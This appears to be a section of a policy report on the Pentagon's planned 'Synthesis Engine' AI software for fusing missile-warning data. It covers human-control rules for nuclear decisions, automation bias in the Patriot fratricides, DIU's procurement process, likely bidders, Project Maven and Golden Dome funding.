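In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). President Biden and China's President Xi had agreed on a similar policy in Lima in November 2024, according to Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024).

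This provision protects the last step, after the president has decided, but does not require a person to check the information that led to the decision. In the same section, Congress describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks but asks for particular care. Congress has therefore encouraged systems like the Synthesis Engine, at least in principle.

The Biden administration's 2024 framework went further than the later rule. It banned the use of AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. A missile warning helps inform such a decision, so the ban would probably have ruled out a fully automated path from the Synthesis Engine to the president.

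That ban has probably lapsed, because Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The public part of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, but it ordered a classified annex, which may mention them.

Congress could add a firmer rule. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. For autonomous weapons and military AI, it would require a way for people to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets. It would also create a central record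 of failures and near misses.

Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, but the Senate's was still a committee text. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check the systems, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

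| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Effect on software that only issues alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 text, due for revision | Probably none, unless it forms part of a weapon system |
| Fiscal 2025 defence act, section 1638 | In force | Encourages it, with care |
| 2024 ban on removing people from nuclear decisions | Probably rescinded | Would have covered alerts that inform the president |
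| Trump's June 2026 memorandum | In force | General duties to test, monitor and control it |
| Senate committee's ban on AI nuclear launch decisions | Draft | None, because it covers only the decision to launch |

### When people trust the machine too much

All these rules assume that a person who can stop a system will do so when it is wrong. Patriot air defence crews could stop their systems during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

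Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated the first case and found that the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed, and that the battery had no link to the wider network that might have helped. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on reacting quickly to general types of threat, and much less on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

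In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks the system was built to stop. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots wrongly shot down two aircraft, or about 0.005% of those flights. Even this low error rate led to three deaths because there were so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles.

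This tendency can be strong. In an experiment for *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Half had help from a computer, which the researchers described as very reliable but not perfect. The gauges were always right. When the computer failed to point out an event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the bad advice about 65% of the time.

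Suppose analysts did the same with the single detector from the earlier example, which raised 990 correct alerts and 999 false ones. They would approve about 650 of the false alerts, so only about 60% of the alerts they passed on would be correct. In the earlier calculation, that share was 95% because analysts were assumed to reject 95% of false alerts.

Experience does not seem to remove the problem. The same research group found that professional pilots made mistakes of this kind in a simulator, and the Patriot crews were also professionals. Trained military crews may still do better than the students, who were tested in a laboratory where nobody could get hurt.

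The Pentagon could test its analysts by mixing false alerts into training sessions, on displays separate from the live system, and recording how many they reject. If they approve most of them, human review is doing little to stop false alerts. Developers could also withhold the system's confidence score until the analyst has judged the evidence, although some threats do not leave time for this.

Trusting alerts too little can be just as deadly as trusting them too much. At Tower 22, the failure was that nobody fired. A crew that has seen many false alerts, or worries about hitting a friendly aircraft, may hesitate when an attack is real.

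### Does speed give people more time to think?

Supporters of faster software argue that it leaves people more time to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. If software cuts the time needed to collect and compare the evidence from three minutes to ten seconds, the president and advisers gain nearly three minutes. In its June request for the Hydra software, DIU argued that manual coordination slows the Space Force down, and that this becomes more dangerous as adversaries use AI to shorten the time available for decisions.

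But people may not use the extra minutes to think. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Staff who receive an answer sooner may expect a decision sooner. Rivals can also reduce each other's time to think, because if one country can strike within five minutes of an alert, its opponent has a reason to be able to strike within four.

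Good information does not always end an alarm quickly. In the June 1980 alert, the officers' checklists caused the delay, which faster software would not have fixed.

The danger may be greatest before a missile is launched. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 article by Daniel Boguslaw in The New Republic, examines "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop missiles on the ground through cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes. Boguslaw argues that using AI to predict launches could speed up pre-emptive attacks on nuclear forces. The article draws on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, but doesn't identify a case in which an AI prediction led to such an attack.

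The concern is still plausible, because a prediction is much harder to check than a detection. If software reports that a missile is in the air, radar should confirm or refute it within minutes, but no sensor can check today whether a 70% chance of a launch tomorrow is correct. A pre-emptive strike would also destroy the evidence of whether the prediction was right. DIU wants the Synthesis Engine to uncover "predictive threat behaviors" and does not mention pre-emptive strikes, but commanders could use the predictions to plan them.

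Which argument is stronger depends on whether anyone makes sure the time the software saves is used to check the alert, not to act sooner. For example, a rule could forbid any irreversible action until radar confirms an attack, and let the software do everything else as fast as it can. For nuclear retaliation, such a rule would keep most of the benefit of speed and remove much of the danger.

It would not work for interceptors that have to hit a missile while its engines are burning. In the example above, the whole decision had to fit into 35 seconds, long before most radars could detect anything. If the Pentagon wants those interceptors to stop a large attack, it will have to let software fire them. Before putting the interceptors into service, officials would have to decide when the software may do so.

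## Who might build the system, and which programmes would use it?

DIU had not publicly named a supplier for the Synthesis Engine by early December 2026, which is normal because its awards have taken nearly half a year on average. It had not named a customer either, but its usual way of working gives some clues, and several Pentagon programmes need software of this kind.

### From proposal to production

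The purchase has six steps:

1. Companies send in a short written proposal, alone or with partners. The deadline was the end of 24 September 2026. DIU normally accepts no more than five pages or 15 slides, according to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025).
2. DIU invites the most promising bidders to a second round. They receive further details, pitch their product and give a rough breakdown of its cost.
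3. Bidders demonstrate the software in an unclassified test environment. DIU makes this part of the competition but does not say in which round it happens.
4. DIU asks the successful bidders for a full proposal and negotiates a prototype agreement. It may ask companies to team up.
5. The winners build their prototypes, usually over 12 to 24 months.
6. If a prototype succeeds, one or more Pentagon organisations can order the product without another competition.

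DIU aims to sign an agreement 60 to 90 days after receiving a proposal, which in this case would mean by 23 December. But GAO found that 85% of DIU's awards from fiscal 2016 to 2023 missed the 90-day goal, with an average of about 172 days. At that pace, DIU would choose a supplier in mid-March 2027 and have a finished prototype between March 2028 and March 2029. The Hydra competition took a similar time, at most about six months.

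Half a year is still quick for a large defence purchase. The Congressional Research Service cites an average of 322 days for high-value competitive purchases between fiscal 2019 and 2022, compared with 31 days for competitive purchases of all sizes. The second average presumably includes many routine orders, so neither is an ideal comparison for experimental software.

Prototype agreements are usually small. DIU and its partners committed about $1.7 billion to 450 of them in those eight years, an average of $3.8 million each. The 62 that led to production have a combined ceiling of more than $5.5 billion, or about $89 million each. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, so actual spending could be much lower. Still, the difference explains why a company might accept a poor deal on the prototype.

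DIU's notice allows a production order once the company has completed the prototype project "or portions thereof". The notice has no accuracy target, so fast software that was often wrong might still qualify unless the agreement set such a target.

### Who may bid

The competition is open to American and foreign companies, but federal law restricts who can receive a prototype agreement of this type. DIU lists three ways to qualify:

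- A "nontraditional" defence contractor makes a significant contribution to the project.
- All the participants are small businesses.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost. For a $6 million prototype, that would be $2 million.

GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) mentions a fourth route, in which a senior procurement official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

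Large companies can still meet these conditions. A traditional contractor can qualify by bringing in a nontraditional partner or by sharing the cost, and some very large firms count as nontraditional themselves. GAO counts Microsoft among them, with $1.7 billion from such agreements between fiscal 2021 and 2024.

The security rules are probably a higher barrier for a start-up. A winner must be able to obtain a facility clearance, which permits a company to handle classified work. It must also assign staff cleared for top-secret and "sensitive compartmented" information, which is intelligence open only to people approved for that material. Both requirements last through any later production contract. A foreign bidder would probably need an American subsidiary or partner to meet them.

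DIU is trying to lower this barrier. In September 2026, it announced that it would sponsor facility clearances for selected start-ups before they win a major contract (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). Each start-up would share its plans or product information, and DIU would hold the start-up's clearance for more than a year. The agency that grants clearances says it now processes these companies five to six times as fast because it checks staff, buildings and equipment at the same time.

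Sponsorship for a facility clearance could help a small bidder for the Synthesis Engine, but DIU has not linked the sponsorship to that project. The first round will cover one field of technology, which officials did not identify. A facility clearance also does not give individual engineers access to top-secret reports.

### What happened to earlier prototypes

GAO looked closely at six DIU projects. Three resemble the Synthesis Engine because they turned large amounts of data into warnings or information for military users.

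| Project | Purpose | Money committed by fiscal 2023 | Result by late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonious Rook | Use commercial data to detect deliberate disruption of satellite navigation | $8.3 million | Three of four prototypes supplying data for operations |
| Cyber Threat Telemetry | Use commercial data to follow hostile activity on computer networks | $3.4 million | Three of four prototypes in production |
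| Real-Time Information and Effects | Give tactical units open-source data, mainly for targeting | $51.3 million | Production agreement awarded |

All three produced something that military users wanted. But GAO chose mostly larger projects, and adoption says little about accuracy.

Across DIU, about half of the projects with at least one finished prototype led to production. Officials told GAO that this was a reasonable level of risk. Even a prototype that works well can fail to reach production because no office has money to buy it, or can wait years for a contract. Two companies finished prototypes of a small underwater drone for the Navy in 2019, and one of them got a production contract in 2023.

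A similar wait would hurt AI software more than it would an underwater drone, because the underlying models could be several generations old by the time the Pentagon ordered the software in quantity. DIU's requirement for components that engineers can upgrade separately should help, if someone funds the upgrades.

### What the government gives up for speed

The main argument for DIU's approach is that it attracts companies that would otherwise stay away. For an earlier project to link government and commercial satellite networks, DIU received 132 proposals and had signed nine agreements by late 2023. It had not set detailed requirements beforehand, so it could learn from what companies offered. An Air Force or intelligence office writing a detailed specification for AI software today could easily ask for technology that is already outdated.

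Toh and Ayoub object that the same flexibility removes protections against waste and poor performance. "Other transaction" agreements are exempt from many competition rules, and companies that sign them do not have to give the government certified cost data. Companies also have more freedom to keep the rights to technology that the government paid them to develop. If the Synthesis Engine's supplier kept control of its software, the Pentagon might have to pay that company for every repair and change, however high the price.

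These objections are weaker for the prototype than for production. Even under ordinary rules, certified cost data became mandatory only above $10 million in 2025, well above the value of the average DIU prototype. The first competition is also open to many bidders. At production, however, the winner of a small contract could receive a far bigger one without competing against rivals that had improved their products in the meantime.

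The Pentagon can limit that risk by switching to a standard contract for production, which DIU's notice allows. It planned to do this for ten of the 18 weapon systems in GAO's 2025 review, and officials said the switch would give them more insight into costs and reduce the risk of overpaying.

Toh and Ayoub also write that most of the money spent through these agreements has gone to the big traditional contractors. This is hard to check from GAO's figures. Ten recipients got 57% of the $62.9 billion committed between fiscal 2021 and 2024, but four of the ten were organisations that manage groups of companies and pass most of the money on. The four traditional contractors in the top ten received $8.2 billion directly, or 13% of the total. They may have received much more through those groups.

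The Army's augmented-reality headset shows the risk of ordering a system too soon. Microsoft received a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion to adapt its commercial headset for soldiers. In 2022, Pentagon auditors found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the device, Toh and Ayoub report. Most soldiers who tried it reported at least one physical problem, according to a 2023 congressional hearing. By then the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and the Army later reduced the order and handed the project to another company. The Synthesis Engine could have similar problems if officials ordered it before deciding how many false alarms and missed threats they would accept.

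DIU has had difficulty evaluating AI before. In 2021 its guidelines asked suppliers to fill in worksheets about the safety and performance of their systems. A DIU review the next year found that companies often left out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check the answers. DIU took the guidelines off its website in 2025, and Toh and Ayoub could not find out whether it still followed them. DIU now demands documents about the Synthesis Engine's models and training data, but these will be useful only if someone has the skills to examine them and can insist on missing answers.

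The Pentagon has cut weapons testing, including half the staff of its operational test office, which makes it harder for others to fill the gap. GAO warned in June 2026 that the push to field weapons faster could outpace that office (Defense News, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). The office may not oversee a small software prototype at all.

Officials reply that delay has its own dangers. Prescott Paulin, who handles industry relations for the Pentagon's research office, told the September conference that adversaries are "not going to pause the bombing while we get compliant". When discussing other transaction agreements with GAO, Pentagon officials said that no type of contract guarantees success and that a good agreement can't make up for a badly planned purchase. They agreed to track how many prototypes lead to standard production contracts.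 The Pentagon had not been doing this systematically, even though it committed more than $16 billion to prototypes in fiscal 2024.

DIU also accepted GAO's criticism that it had no measurable goals for its newest strategy, which focuses on the military's most serious needs. In May 2025 DIU said a working group would set numerical targets and use them in its fiscal 2026 assessment. GAO still lists all six of its recommendations to DIU as open.

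DIU's way of buying suits a cheap experiment with fast-changing software, but it is a weak basis for a large order. DIU could strengthen it by paying two or more companies to build prototypes, as it did in two of the three projects in the table, and by testing all the prototypes on the same data, which the companies would not have seen. The Pentagon could then compare the test results when choosing what to buy.

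### Which companies are working on this?

Peck names two pairs of companies that are combining AI with missile defence. In July 2026, Northrop Grumman announced a partnership with Camgian, an AI firm, to add AI to systems that defend against aircraft and missiles. BAE, a defence contractor, has partnered with Scale AI. Peck reports no test results from either pair and does not say whether they bid for the Synthesis Engine. For now, the partnerships are evidence of commercial interest, but outsiders cannot judge from the announcements how well the software works.

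Both pairs would fit DIU's rules if Camgian and Scale AI count as nontraditional. The large partner would bring knowledge of missile defence and staff with clearances, and the smaller one would bring AI. The Army has also paid Scale AI more than $100 million since 2021 to label training data. That experience could help with intelligence reports, where general-purpose models still make many mistakes. Scale AI also has a contract to prototype language models for military planning.

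Anduril, which makes drones and military software, may have an advantage because the Space Force already uses its Lattice software. Toh and Ayoub report that Lattice connects streams of surveillance data from space. But when the Navy used Lattice to control another company's drone boats off California, it had trouble coordinating them and stopped the exercise for safety reasons. Anduril said it later fixed the problem, which was getting the two companies' software to work together. The Synthesis Engine would have to connect many more systems than the Navy exercise did.

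Other candidates include firms that already track satellites, such as ExoAnalytic, which worked on DIU's earlier display software, and Slingshot Aerospace, which built Agatha. They can handle orbital data but would probably need partners for missile warning and classified reports.

### Maven, the Pentagon's existing fusion software

The Pentagon already has a large system, Project Maven, that uses AI to combine data. It began in 2017 as a trial with Google, Palantir and other companies, whose software searched drone video and satellite images for people and objects. Maven has since become a permanent programme with its own budget, and its sources now include radar, infrared sensors, mobile-phone locations and social media.

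Most users see the results through the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies. It lets them search the military's data in one place, displays the battlefield and provides AI tools that help them choose targets. American forces have used Maven to identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, and in the war with Iran. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Smart System through 2029, almost three times what it had budgeted in 2024.

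Maven shows that the Pentagon can take a fusion system from the laboratory into wide use. Maven's accuracy is much harder to judge. Military leaders say it has greatly reduced the time it takes to find and strike targets, but a faster strike may still hit the wrong building. Toh and Ayoub argue that many such claims about military AI remain untested.

The Pentagon may want a second system, even if Maven already combines radar, images and other data, because Maven was developed around objects on the ground. An analyst who doubts whether a vehicle is a missile launcher can often ask for another picture, which is seldom possible for a warhead in space. Tracking a warhead also requires orbital calculations and physical models that searching drone video does not.

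The two systems could still work together. DIU wants software that connects to existing command systems and displays, so the Synthesis Engine could send its alerts to Maven, where an officer could view them on the same map as ground forces. DIU's notice does not mention Maven, so this is only one way the Pentagon might use the software.

A Maven connection might also leave the Pentagon dependent on one supplier. The Pentagon has bought licences for the Smart System as a commercial product, which exempts Palantir from providing certified cost data. Toh and Ayoub argue that commercial prices are a poor guide because the military needs unusual features, such as the ability to handle secrets. Their argument would apply equally to the Synthesis Engine.

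### Golden Dome and its command system

Golden Dome is the most obvious large programme that could use better fusion software. It is meant to protect the United States with several layers of sensors and weapons, some in service and others new. The Pentagon has not published the design. It aims to have a first working version by the summer of 2028 and the complete shield in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

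The command-and-control network has to link all these parts, and General Guetlein, who runs the programme, has called it the "secret sauce". A consortium of nine companies guides its development. Suppose a Space Force satellite detects a launch, an Army radar follows the missile and a Navy ship has the best chance of hitting it. The network has to combine the readings into one track, choose the ship and send it the data in a form its computers can use.

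The programme held its first two large tests in 2026, at least one of them in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the vice director, said the tests were meant to check software and new links between sensors and weapons over larger areas than before. Companies could attend even if their products were not part of an official programme. Gibson plans bigger and more complex tests over the next year.

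In November, deputy director Marcia Holmes said that the command system had "passed with flying colors" in multiple tests. Officials have released too few details to judge its accuracy. The tests may have shown that the software can carry a message from a new sensor to an old weapon, which would be real progress, without requiring it to tell a warhead from decoys. Gibson also said he wanted tests to find out where the system fails, so if it passed these easily, the next ones should be harder.

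### Can Golden Dome pay for it?

The programme's own cost projection was $180 billion in August 2026, and Guetlein has also cited $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years, more than six times as much. The figures may not cover the same period or equipment, and outsiders have to make assumptions about a design they haven't seen. Senate appropriators, who draft the chamber's spending bills, want an independent estimate within 90 days of their bill becoming law.

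Golden Dome's funding for fiscal 2027 is uncertain because the Pentagon requested most of it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. Congress provided nearly $25 billion that way in 2025. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested another $17.1 billion through reconciliation and only $398 million through the regular budget. In August, Guetlein warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made the money a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*).

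In November, the appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular request, for a total of about $9.8 billion. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, describes this as a deep cut, and the total is 56% of what the Pentagon wanted. But it would raise the programme's regular funding almost twenty-five-fold. The Republican-led committee said it supports Golden Dome and that relying on one-time money threatens the programme's success.

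Holmes said the stopgap law then funding the government was not a concern for the programme, because it had already committed all its 2026 money to contracts. That protects current work but does not pay for the additional tests Gibson wants. Smith (2026) reports in *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* that the White House asked Congress on 23 November to include more Golden Dome money in the next stopgap law. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* reports that the request was for $5 billion.

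A typical DIU prototype would cost less than a thousandth of that sum, so the Synthesis Engine could still be built after a budget cut. Its long-term use is more vulnerable, because it would need years of funding for secure computers, round-the-clock support, retraining and tests, and new software is easier to cancel than satellites already under construction.

### Who is the likely customer?

DIU's notice does not name Golden Dome, and no public source confirms a connection. The argument for one is that DIU wants a current picture of space and missile threats that can drive automated command and control, and Golden Dome's commanders will need the same kind of picture.

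Golden Dome may not use the system, however. It already has nine companies working on its command system, and in August 2026 the Pentagon opened a separate channel for commercial technology firms that want to work on the shield (Edwards, 2026, *DOW Unveils Golden Dome for America Hub*). A prototype finished between March 2028 and March 2029 would also arrive either just before the deadline for the shield's first version or after it, so the software could more easily join a later version.

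The Space Force is at least as plausible a customer. Its operators track foreign satellites and try to predict which could threaten American ones. This work once depended heavily on classified intelligence, but operators now make growing use of commercial data and AI, according to *Space Force opens secretive space tracking to commercial firms* (Erwin, 2026). Software that combined classified and commercial sources would suit them well, and they could start by using it for satellites, where a false alarm does less harm than in missile warning.

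The Synthesis Engine probably has a customer, though DIU has not named one. DIU normally starts a project when another part of the Pentagon brings it a problem, and those partners supplied more than 90% of the money for its earlier prototypes. In five of the six projects that GAO examined, documents written before the award identified a possible route to long-term use. DIU may have similar documents for the Synthesis Engine that it has not published.

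More than one organisation could use the Synthesis Engine, since DIU's terms allow several to order the same product. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that American forces overseas could also use Golden Dome's command system. If the Synthesis Engine became part of that system, crews defending a base abroad might receive its alerts. They would face shorter-range missiles and have less time to check each alert, so testers would need to measure false alarms and missed threats again under those conditions.
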